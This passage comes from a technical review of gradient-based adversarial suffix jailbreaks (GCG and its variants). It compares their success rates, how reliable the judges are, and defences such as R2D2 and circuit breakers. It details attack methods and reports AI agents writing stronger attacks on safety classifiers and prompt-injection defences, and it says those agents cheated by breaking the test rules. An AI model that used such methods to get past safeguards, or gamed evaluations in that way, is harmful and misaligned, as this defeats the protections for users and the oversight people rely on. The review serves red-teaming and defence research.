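Xu and colleagues report a 100% success rate for I-GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for GCG, but I-GCG also changes the target and starts from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request. When every search had to start from the same fixed suffix, I-GCG reached only 68%, even with up to 1,000 iterations. In the universal search by Xiao and colleagues, I-GCG reached 29.8% and GCG 43.7%. The good starting point seems to have contributed much of the original gain.

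### Making each check cheaper

Since the exact checks take up nearly all of the compute, the obvious way to reduce it is to do fewer of them. Probe sampling uses a much smaller model to score all the candidates, then runs the large model only on the most promising ones. It also runs both models on a small random sample of candidates to measure how closely their scores agree. The closer the agreement, the fewer candidates the large model has to check. If the small model has 1% as many weights as the large one and leaves 64 of the 512 candidates, an iteration takes about an eighth as much compute as before. Xu and colleagues measured a 56% success rate for this method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, about the same as for GCG, so pre-screening does not appear to lose good candidates.

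Continuous relaxation, the approach behind GBDA and PEZ, doesn't test candidate suffixes. Newer versions adjust a mixture of tokens in each slot and gradually push it towards a single token. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass, so about 170 steps take as much compute as one iteration of GCG. GBDA and PEZ did badly on chat models, but some of their successors do better. PGD takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest valid set of token proportions.

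Soft-GCG, from Cakar and colleagues, adds random noise to the mixtures and slowly lowers a temperature that controls how evenly the tokens mix. By the end, almost all the weight in each slot is on one token, so little changes when the program picks that token. A run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. Soft-GCG also had a higher success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, as measured by the refusal-phrase rule.

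Soft-GCG did much worse on Google's Gemma 3 models. By the same loose rule, it succeeded on 58% of requests for the 1-billion-weight version, 34% for the 4-billion version, and none for the 12-billion version. Larger models may be better trained to refuse, but Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens also gives the search far more proportions to adjust, and Cakar and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

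A tester who has already found many suffixes can train a model to write new ones. AmpleGCG, which is trained on successful GCG suffixes, can produce hundreds for a new request very quickly. The searches for training suffixes are run once, and each further request takes almost no compute. However, Xu and colleagues measured lower success rates for AmpleGCG than for GCG, at 28% versus 54% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 66% versus 98% on Vicuna. AmpleGCG may still be worthwhile for someone with thousands of requests to test.

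### Starting in more places

GCG optimizes a single suffix for 500 steps, so a bad change early on may waste the rest of the run. The BOSS method of Xiao and colleagues uses the same 500 steps to do ten runs of 30 steps each, select four of the ten resulting suffixes, and continue each of those for 50 steps.

BOSS's selection rule is designed for universal suffixes. A suffix can have a low average loss because it works extremely well on easy requests, even if it is far from working on hard ones. For each suffix, BOSS first counts the requests with a loss below a threshold. It then chooses among the suffixes with high counts using both the average loss over all requests and the average over the harder half.

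On Llama-2-7B-Chat, BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. Using its new rule only to choose which runs to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2%. GCG's weakness is therefore partly in how it chooses the final suffix, which takes little compute to fix.

Xiao and colleagues report that BOSS also cut the search time from 471 to 195 minutes, and they credit the staged search. But the total number of steps and the number of candidates per step are unchanged, so the compute should be about the same, and the paper doesn't explain where the saving comes from. The preprint also looks unfinished in places. A note under one appendix table says the standard deviations are placeholders. The improvement in success rate is plausible, but the faster time needs an independent check.

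### Readable text and other positions

Filters can often detect a GCG suffix because it looks so unlike ordinary text, so some methods search only for readable text. AutoDAN starts from readable prompts and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful versions and recombines them. This restriction lowers the success rate mainly on better-defended models. Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 26% for AutoDAN and 54% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 96% and 92% on the weakly defended Mistral-7B-Instruct.

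A search can also take its candidates from a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. Such a search needs only the target model's output probabilities, so a tester with grey-box access could run it. However, readability matters mainly for attacks on a hosted service that has filters.

The adversarial tokens can also come before the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the tokens either before or after the request. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (60%, against 45% for suffixes), but suffixes did better on Mistral-7B-Instruct (94%, against 71% for prefixes).

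Moving a finished string to the other end of the request sometimes helped too. On Vicuna, prefixes worked on 83% of requests when left at the start, and on 99% when Eddoubi and colleagues counted a success in either position. The extra test requires one more reply per request, which takes negligible compute compared with the search. Searching for a prefix takes more compute than searching for a suffix because the request comes after the part that changes, so the model has to process it again for every candidate.

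### The same compute for everyone

Most of these gains were reported in papers that introduce a new method and compare it with older ones at their default settings. The papers use different models, requests and judges, and they usually count iterations, even though one method's iteration can take many times as much compute as another's. Panfilov and colleagues ran 33 published methods with 10^17 FLOP each, a little over a quarter of the compute used in the default run calculated above.

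They tested each method on making a model produce strings of random tokens. This task measures only how well the method searches, because it doesn't require judging what counts as compliance. They also used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to look for better settings for 25 of the methods, with 100 trials per method. The table gives the loss per target token (lower is better) for some of them, averaged over five models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

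| Method | What it changes | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Probe sampling | Small model screens candidates | 4.10 | |
| MC-GCG | Several swaps per step | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| MAC | Averages gradients over time | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| TAO | Ranks tokens by direction | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| PGD | Continuous relaxation | 4.44 | |
| ADC | Continuous relaxation | 4.47 | 6.03 |

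MC-GCG is the multi-swap part of I-GCG on its own. (Panfilov and colleagues use the name I-GCG for an unrelated method, which changes how the gradient passes back through the model's layers. With tuned settings it had the lowest average of all the published methods, 2.51.)

GCG, the original 2023 method, does exactly as well with tuned settings as TAO does with its defaults. Three years of new methods produced only modest gains over GCG, and a tester could have got much the same benefit by tuning it. Tuning doesn't always help, however. For ADC, it lowered the loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89.

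The test is unfair to some methods because Panfilov and colleagues removed anything specific to refusals to make the methods comparable, including TAO's refusal term and the classifier in the REINFORCE method. Without the classifier it was built around, the REINFORCE version of GCG came near the bottom, with a loss of about 16. A poor result in this test doesn't mean that a method is poor at getting past refusals.

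### Letting AI agents write the search

Panfilov and colleagues then had AI coding agents try to improve on these methods. The main agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had the code of the published methods, past results and a log of its own attempts. In each round it wrote a new search program, ran it with a fixed FLOP budget, recorded the outcome and decided what to try next. For the random-token task, the agents got 100 experiments, the same number Optuna had for each method.

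The best program that Claude wrote for Qwen2.5-7B reached a loss of 0.12 per token on the strings it was developed on, compared with 1.70 for the best result from Optuna. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 89% and 18% for a typical target token. On held-out strings, the losses were 0.26 and 2.45, so the program had not merely overfit to the development strings.

The agents also attacked two models built for security. One was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that checks whether messages break a policy. An attack succeeds if the model labels a dangerous request as harmless. Panfilov and colleagues tested attacks on the model with 40 held-out queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best program written by an agent succeeded on 80% of them, and the best earlier method on 47.5%.

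A gap of 13 in 40 is unlikely to be luck. But the paper gives inconsistent success rates for another of the agents' programs on this model, with 75% in the main results and 40% in an appendix.

The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in material such as emails or web pages. The attacker put text in such material that was meant to make the model print one harmless word instead of doing what the user had asked. The best agent-written programs succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned earlier methods. On the version with 8 billion weights, the agents' best result was 92%.

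The agents had developed these programs on the random-token task, using a different and much smaller model, and nobody had adapted them to Meta-SecAlign or to this kind of attack. A developer's defence may therefore face strong search programs that were written without any knowledge of it. However, these attacks worked directly on tokens, and Panfilov and colleagues did not require the suffixes to produce the same tokens when typed as text, so some might fail for an attacker who can only submit text prompts.

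### Where the gains came from

Most of the agents' progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting the settings. In the first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, Claude tried MAC's averaged gradients and TAO's ranking separately, and each gave a loss of about 4.2. Combining and tuning them reduced the loss to 1.8. Gradually changing how randomly the program drew its candidates, along with more tuning, reduced it to 1.2.

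Some of the settings were far from those people had used. One program gave the newest gradient a weight of only 9% in the running average, compared with MAC's default of 60%. It also checked 80 candidates per step instead of 256, which allows more steps for the same compute.

On the random-token task, Claude and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, independently arrived at the same algorithm. It combines ADC with the gradient change used by the method that had done best after tuning.

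The newer ideas were mostly ways of getting a stalled search moving again. One program changes a few tokens at random whenever the search has gone too long without progress. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suggest this may be partly due to their setup, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher would test smaller pieces.

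The agents also cheated. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then began to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed, try many random starting points, and start each run from the previous run's best suffix. The loss fell to 0.03, but the resulting programs did not work well on held-out queries. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, noticed within eight attempts that it could put the target string into the starting suffix. Panfilov and colleagues excluded these versions from the main comparison. Anyone who uses agents in this way needs test cases that the agents can't see.

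Each agent ran on an ordinary subscription costing between $20 and $200 and used five A100s. With GPT-5.5, an experiment on the random-token task took about 19 minutes on average, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. A developer can easily afford that before a release, but so can many of the people who download the model afterwards. Panfilov and colleagues argue that a new defence should have to withstand at least this kind of attack.

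The agents' program with the lowest loss on Qwen is a stronger attack than GCG on most of the five models, but a weaker one on Llama 2. Its loss there was 4.49, compared with 4.15 for GCG with default settings and 3.05 for GCG after tuning. Testers can't know in advance which search will do best on an unreleased model, so it makes sense to divide the compute among several methods and tune at least one of them on that model.

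## How often does the search succeed, and who decides what counts?

Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat include 9%, 34.5% and 88%, although the model's weights are the same in every paper. The papers differ in the length of the search, the requests used and the criteria for counting a reply as compliance.

### The first results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own collection of 500 harmful requests. They counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. In one test they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. In another they searched for a universal suffix using 25 requests, then tried it on 100 new ones.

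| Model | Separate suffixes, 100 requests | Universal suffix, 25 training requests | Universal suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The search succeeds more often against Vicuna than against Llama 2 because Vicuna's developers trained it mainly to imitate ChatGPT's conversations, while Meta put Llama 2 through several rounds of manual attacks and further safety training.

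The universal suffix's better result on Llama 2 is stranger, since it should be easier to find a suffix that works on one request than one that works on many. Zou and colleagues don't test why, but two explanations are plausible. The universal search puts more compute into its one suffix, because by the end it checks every candidate against 25 requests. Those requests also have 25 different targets, so a swap that only makes one target's wording more likely helps little, and the search is more likely to find a suffix that weakens the refusal itself. In the chess example, a suffix optimised on a single question might raise the probability of "A common opening" without making the model any more likely to go on and discuss chess.

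The comparison is also uneven, because the 56% averages 100 searches, including those that got stuck, while the 84% comes from a single search that evidently went well. Many of the 100 new requests probably also closely resembled some of the 25 used in that search. When Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, merged AdvBench requests that asked for the same thing in different words, only 58 distinct requests remained out of 500.

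### GCG against other attacks

By early 2024, papers on automated attacks had measured success in at least nine different ways, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences under the same conditions. Each model generated up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and the same classifier judged the replies.

The table gives success rates in percent on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which have no accompanying text or image. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply.

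| Model | Request alone | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG, separate suffixes | GCG, universal suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 14B Chat | 9.5 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 64.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 47.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 93.0 | 88.0 | 83.9 |
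| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 83.4 | 70.0 | 97.5 | 90.5 | 82.7 |

GCG was most useful on the Llama 2 models, where prompts in ordinary language almost always failed. On weakly defended models, AutoDAN's readable prompts did as well as GCG or better. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the request alone. Zephyr already complied with 83% of the requests without an attack, so GCG's 90.5% is a gain of only 7.5 percentage points, and the universal suffix produced no gain.

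GCG had the highest average across models at 69%, compared with 68% for AutoDAN and 48% for PAIR. But PAIR's average includes eight closed models on which GCG could not run. On the open models alone, PAIR averaged about 55%.

HarmBench also reverses the earlier result for universal suffixes. Suffixes optimized separately for each request did better on every model in the table, and on Llama 2 70B they succeeded more than six times as often. The universal suffix's advantage in 2023 may have depended on the particular run or on how repetitive the requests were.

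The choice of judge can't explain all the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues measured a 43.7% success rate for a universal GCG suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, more than twice HarmBench's 20.0%, although they used the same classifier and the 200 standard requests. Their three runs had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, so random variation between runs doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The two papers' implementations presumably differ in some way that affects the success rate.

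### Newer models, and whether size helps

In 2025, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three more recent open-weight models. They used AdvBench and a set of harmful coding requests written by GPT-4o. They judged the replies from the two smaller models twice, first by looking for stock refusal phrases and then by asking GPT-4o whether each reply was harmful. The success rates, averaged over ten runs, were:

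| Model | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, refusal phrases | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | | 4.0% | | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, probably because their loss is a more complicated function of the suffix. The data are too limited to support this conclusion. The three models come from three developers who trained them differently, and only the largest reasons before it answers. The search also ran for only 200 steps with 100 candidates each, a total of 20,000 exact checks, or 8% of a default run. A short search lowers the success rate more on a hard model than on an easy one.

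Comparisons within a model family avoid the first problem, and in these Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, 28.0% for the 13-billion version and 36.0% for the 70-billion version. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training matters more than size. The 70-billion result also predates the attack that Tan and colleagues present as the first direct GCG attack to succeed on a model with 20 billion weights.

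The search can also fail even when the model doesn't refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a search for one universal suffix per model on 25 harmful requests. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.28 on new requests, while Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B scored only 0.049 and 0.026 even on the requests used in the search. The Qwen models agreed to help but then wrote about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness. Zou and colleagues had worried about this when they chose targets that restate the request. A judge that only checks for refusals would probably have counted many of these replies as successes.

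*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) reports a success rate of 28% for Llama 3 8B after only 150 steps, on 50 requests from each of HarmBench and AdvBench. For Llama 2 7B, it reports 44% on HarmBench and 54% on AdvBench. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper calls the models both "pretrained" and "safety-aligned", and a model that is only pretrained has had no refusal training for a suffix to overcome.

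### Models that reason before they answer

GCG works because the first words of a reply largely determine whether the model will comply. That connection is weaker in a reasoning model, because the model writes a passage of reasoning, which can run to hundreds of tokens, before it begins its answer.

The tester has to decide whether to put the target string at the start of the model's reasoning or at the start of its answer. A model that begins its reasoning with the target string may still refuse by the end. If the string goes at the start of the answer, its probability depends on the reasoning before it, which changes whenever the suffix changes. The tester could generate new reasoning for each candidate suffix, but this would take far more compute than an ordinary check. Reusing one fixed passage of reasoning takes less compute, but the model might never produce that passage in response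 to the final suffix.

GPT-OSS-20B's low rates fit the idea that reasoning helps a model resist attack. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model uses its reasoning to check whether a reply would be harmful, and that this check is less reliable for code, where harmful intent is harder to recognise. But because the search was so small, 4% is weak evidence of resistance. The AI-written programs described in the previous section succeeded on 80% of test queries against OpenAI's safeguard model of the same size, although their task was to make it mislabel a request rather than answer one.

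*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of a model with and without reasoning. These attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and succeed if the agent follows them. Suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B were tried on two versions of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Suffixes made for a single task worked 24.4% of the time on the ordinary version and 21.7% on the "Thinking" version. For universal suffixes, the rates were 29.6% and 22.3%. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, so these differences could easily be noise. The suffixes were also not optimised against either version, so measuring how much reasoning protects a model would require running the search directly on both.

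### What counts as compliance

The simplest judge searches each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute, but it can miss a refusal in unusual words, or count a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then gives a full answer.

Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 600 replies. AdvBench's phrase list matched the human labels 70% of the time, a GPT-4 grader 88%, and their own classifier, a Llama 2 model trained on GPT-4's judgements, 93%. When they gave the judges random harmless paragraphs instead of replies, the phrase list correctly rejected only 28% of them.

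Even a perfect classifier needs a definition of success. Under HarmBench's rules, a reply that merely discusses the request doesn't count, but a genuine attempt that fails does. If the request is for a program, the reply must contain code, but the code doesn't have to work. This separates the effect of a model's safety training from its ability. A model that tries to help and makes a mistake has still failed to refuse, and a more capable successor with the same safety training might not make the mistake.

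That definition suits a test of refusals, but it overstates how much harm the replies could do. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, built a stricter judge called BabyBLUE. It starts with HarmBench's classifier, then checks whether the reply is coherent and relevant. Depending on the request, it may also run any code in a sandbox or compare the facts with an expert's answer. Mei and colleagues applied three judges to universal GCG attacks on a new set of requests:

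| Model | Refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier | BabyBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 58% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70% | 57% | 31% |

On Llama 2, the strictest judge accepted less than a fifth as many replies as the phrase list did. In some of the rejected replies, the model argues against the request while appearing to fulfil it, or starts on the subject and drifts away. Other replies are confidently wrong. Mei and colleagues also think that a GCG suffix that gets past the refusal can make the reply incoherent, because the suffix contains gibberish.

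Human experts then reviewed 200 replies from various attacks and judged 90 of them (45%) truly harmful. The phrase list flagged 95 replies, giving a success rate of 47.5%, close to the experts' figure. But only 40 of those 95 were harmful, and the list missed the other 50 harmful replies, so its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. HarmBench's classifier flagged 110 replies, of which 70 were harmful, and BabyBLUE flagged 79, of which 68 were. BabyBLUE did best, though its designers built it to apply much the same standard as the experts. A tester who compared only the overall success rates with the experts' would have chosen the phrase list, the least accurate of the three.

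Judges can also be less accurate on replies from attacked models than on the ordinary replies they were validated on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four trained judges, including HarmBench's, with human labels on 6,642 replies. The replies came from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models under five kinds of prompting, including two versions of GCG. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample made them look worse than they would on all replies, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result shows that judges are poor at telling real compliance from convincing imitations, and success rates depend on those cases.

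When a general-purpose language model does the grading, its reliability depends heavily on which model is used and how the instructions are worded, according to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025). Optimised text can also inflate the scores it gives, and an adversarial suffix might influence the grader if it is shown along with the request. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw the original request without any adversarial text, and the same precaution makes sense for a model.

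### One hundred replies, two success rates

Suppose a tester attacks the model that refuses to discuss chess. The tester asks it 100 questions, each with the suffix added, and checks the replies against a phrase list. A chess player then reads the replies and accepts only correct answers. The numbers are invented.

| What the reply does | Replies | Success by phrase list | Success by chess player |
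|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a stock phrase | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Apologises, then answers correctly | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers correctly | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Describes an opening that doesn't exist | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Agrees, then writes about cooking | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Produces nonsense | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 35 |

The search's success rate is 70% by the phrase list and 35% by the chess player's judgment. Under HarmBench's rules it would be 47%, because they would also count the 12 invented openings as attempts to answer.

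*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends correcting a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positives that are right. Here 30 of the phrase list's 70 successes are right, so the corrected rate is 70% × 30/70 = 30%. This is much closer to the chess player's 35% but still too low, because the correction doesn't restore the five good answers the list missed. To find those, someone also has to read a sample of the replies the judge rejected.

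### Other choices that move the rate

A tester who runs the search several times per request can report either the average success rate or the share of requests on which any run succeeded. The second figure can be much higher. If every run had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because the runs tend to fail on the same difficult requests. Eddoubi and colleagues call the second figure ASR@k, where k is the number of attempts. It is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve, but it can't fairly be compared with another paper's single-attempt rate.

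Sampling several replies to the same prompt has a similar effect. When Zou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2, they sampled eight replies to each request and counted a success if any one complied. This is reasonable if the judge is accurate, since real users can also ask for another reply. But every extra reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies. Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that one of them, Best-of-N, benefits especially from false positives.

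When a phrase list is used to judge success, the measured success rate also depends on the length of the reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the model could write could shift success rates by up to 30%, so they fixed the number at 512.

The success rate also depends on the chat template, which puts standing instructions and markers around the user's message. A suffix found with one template may fail with another. Zou and colleagues kept each model's default template, and Mazeika and colleagues list the standing instructions as a factor that may affect a model's resistance. A success rate measured with those instructions may not apply to a downloaded copy whose owner has removed them.

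The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of attack. HarmBench includes 100 contextual requests, which supply a passage of text and ask for something specific based on it. GCG succeeded on 58% of these against Llama 2 7B Chat and 68% against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 34.5% and 36% of standard requests. A model's help would also matter more for contextual requests. One of HarmBench's developers searched Google for answers and found them for half of a sample of 20 AdvBench requests, but for none of 20 contextual ones.

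The position of the adversarial tokens also affects the success rate. *SlotGCG* (2026) searches for the places in a prompt where inserted tokens have the most influence, instead of putting them all at the end. Combined with I-GCG, the method reached a 94% success rate on Llama-2-13B. It improved most of the GCG-based attacks tried across six models, with especially large gains on the Llama models. A model that resists every suffix a tester can find may still fail against the same number of tokens placed elsewhere in the prompt.

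## What does it mean when the search finds nothing?

A working suffix proves that the model has a weakness, and the tester can run it again, pass it to a colleague and read the replies. A search that finds no suffix (a null result) shows only that this program, with these settings and this much compute, didn't find one. After an open-weight release, anyone can try again with a different program.

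How much a null result should reassure the developer depends on $s$, the chance that the search finds a suffix when one exists. Suppose the developer of the model that refuses chess questions believes there is a 90% chance that some suffix works. After a null result, that chance falls to

$$P(\text{suffix exists} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{0.9\,(1-s)}{0.9\,(1-s) + 0.1}$$

Suppose a developer believes, before searching, that there is a 90% chance an adversarial suffix exists. If the search finds existing suffixes half the time, finding nothing lowers that probability only to 82%, so the developer has learned very little. If it finds them 95% of the time, the probability falls to 31%. Nobody knows the search's success rate on a new model, but it can be low, as it was for the two older methods that Carlini and colleagues tested on problems with known solutions.

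### Why a search can fail

A search may find nothing because the model is robust, which is the welcome explanation, and working suffixes don't exist or are extremely rare. The search itself may also be at fault. It may have stopped too early, started from a string that no single swap improves, or aimed at words this model would never use. For example, if a developer trains a model to open every answer with a greeting, the model is very unlikely to start a reply with "A common opening", even when it is willing to discuss chess.

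The gradient can also mislead the search. Suppose an image classifier rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never moves it to another level, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a search that follows it makes no progress. Yet a slightly larger change would fool the classifier as easily as it would without the rounding. Researchers call this an obfuscated gradient, after the 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cite that paper in arguing that language-model researchers have forgotten its lesson, which is to test a defence with attacks designed to beat it.

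GCG has some protection against uninformative gradients because it checks every candidate's exact loss. If the gradient were useless, GCG would become a random search, which is slower but can still make progress. Checking the loss doesn't help if the loss itself is nearly flat, or if a low loss doesn't lead to compliance.

### Training against the search

The models most likely to produce a null result are those whose developers trained them to resist this kind of attack. Mazeika and colleagues built one with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which runs GCG during training. Generating a suffix from scratch takes about 20 minutes on an A100 for a 7-billion-weight model, far too slow to repeat thousands of times. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 test cases and keeps improving them. Each round goes as follows:

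1. Draw eight test cases from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it is now.
3. Adjust the model's weights to make the target string less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

The losses for the target and the refusal are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt})$$

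If a suffix has raised the target's probability to 0.9, the first loss is 2.3, and training strongly pushes that probability down. When the probability is 0.02, the loss is only 0.02. Every 50 rounds, the program replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The full 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating 4,000 suffixes from scratch (eight for each round) would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

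The table compares the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and similar training but no R2D2. The figures are success rates on HarmBench's standard requests. TAP is similar to PAIR, but its attacking language model tries several revisions of a prompt at once and drops the weak ones.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
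| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

R2D2 trained the model specifically to keep GCG's loss high, so the loss stayed high however long the search ran. A tester who ran only GCG would have reported a perfect result, and the loss plots would have supported it, even though TAP succeeded against the same model on three requests out of four.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports further results for the R2D2 model that help explain the gap. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of the paper's requests, while prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue, succeeded on 46.9%. R2D2's training seems to have made the opening of a harmful answer very unlikely but to have done much less to prevent the rest. GCG has to make the model produce that opening, whereas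 PAIR and TAP can succeed without it.

The R2D2 model complied with 48% of HarmBench's contextual requests when nobody attacked it, but with only 21% when GCG added a suffix. It had probably learned to refuse prompts containing gibberish. On requests like these, the search makes the model look safer than asking without a suffix does.

R2D2 also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary conversation, but it is unclear by how much. Both papers report that the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which rates a model's replies. For the comparison model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mazeika and colleagues report 6.5 and the circuit-breaker paper reports 7.6.

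### Training the inside of the model

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations during training instead of its input text. It uses gradient descent to find a small change in the activations that pushes the model towards complying, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. Activations can change smoothly, so each attack takes only a few gradient steps and far less compute than a GCG run. Developers hope that many different suffixes change the activations in similar ways, so that this training also protects against suffixes nobody has found yet. But the training only covers changes up to a certain size, in certain layers, both chosen by the developer.

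There is some reason to take a null result more seriously when the model was trained against this kind of search. Nasr and colleagues write that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised during training, and then only against the kind of attack used. R2D2's results fit that description well.

Circuit breakers take another approach, and try to stop a harmful answer after it has begun. In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues start with two copies of a model and train only one of them. They run both on a set of harmful texts, $x_s$, and on a set of ordinary conversations, $x_r$, and compare the activations. If $h$ stands for the activations of the original and $h'$ for those of the trained copy, the loss is

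$$L = c_s \max\bigl(0, \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\bigr) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert$$

The first term falls to zero when the copy's activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original's. The second term keeps the copy's activations the same as the original's on all other text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. If a suffix gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, the model's activations should move away from the original's, and the answer should turn into nonsense or a refusal.

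Circuit breakers at first seemed very effective. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, while hardly changing the model's MT-Bench score. The model also seemed to withstand an embedding attack, in which the attacker feeds in arbitrary numbers instead of tokens. That attack's success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6%.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) were suspicious of the embedding result. In other fields, an attacker who can set the input numbers freely succeeds every time, so a success rate of 9.6% suggested a fault in the attack. They found that the attack was very sensitive to its step size, so they changed the optimiser. It also started from a row of identical letters, and the model kept writing that letter after producing the target, so they started from a readable instruction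 instead. Finally, they had the model write a reply after every five steps, up to 20 replies per request, and counted a success if any reply complied.

| Attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| Embedding attack, original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| With a new optimiser and starting string | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| With up to 20 replies per request as well | 100% | 100% |

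Schwinn and Geisler's check by hand suggests that the judge's mistakes didn't inflate these rates much. They found one error among 20 replies that the judge had marked as harmful, and other replies to that request had complied. Among 20 replies marked as harmless, they found three harmful ones.

Only someone with the model's weights can run an embedding attack, so this result left open the possibility that circuit breakers protected against text attacks. A year later, Nasr and colleagues largely ruled this out. They trained a language model to write attack prompts by rewarding it for the ones that worked, and its prompts succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers. GCG's low success rate had therefore come from the limits of GCG itself.

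### One forbidden word

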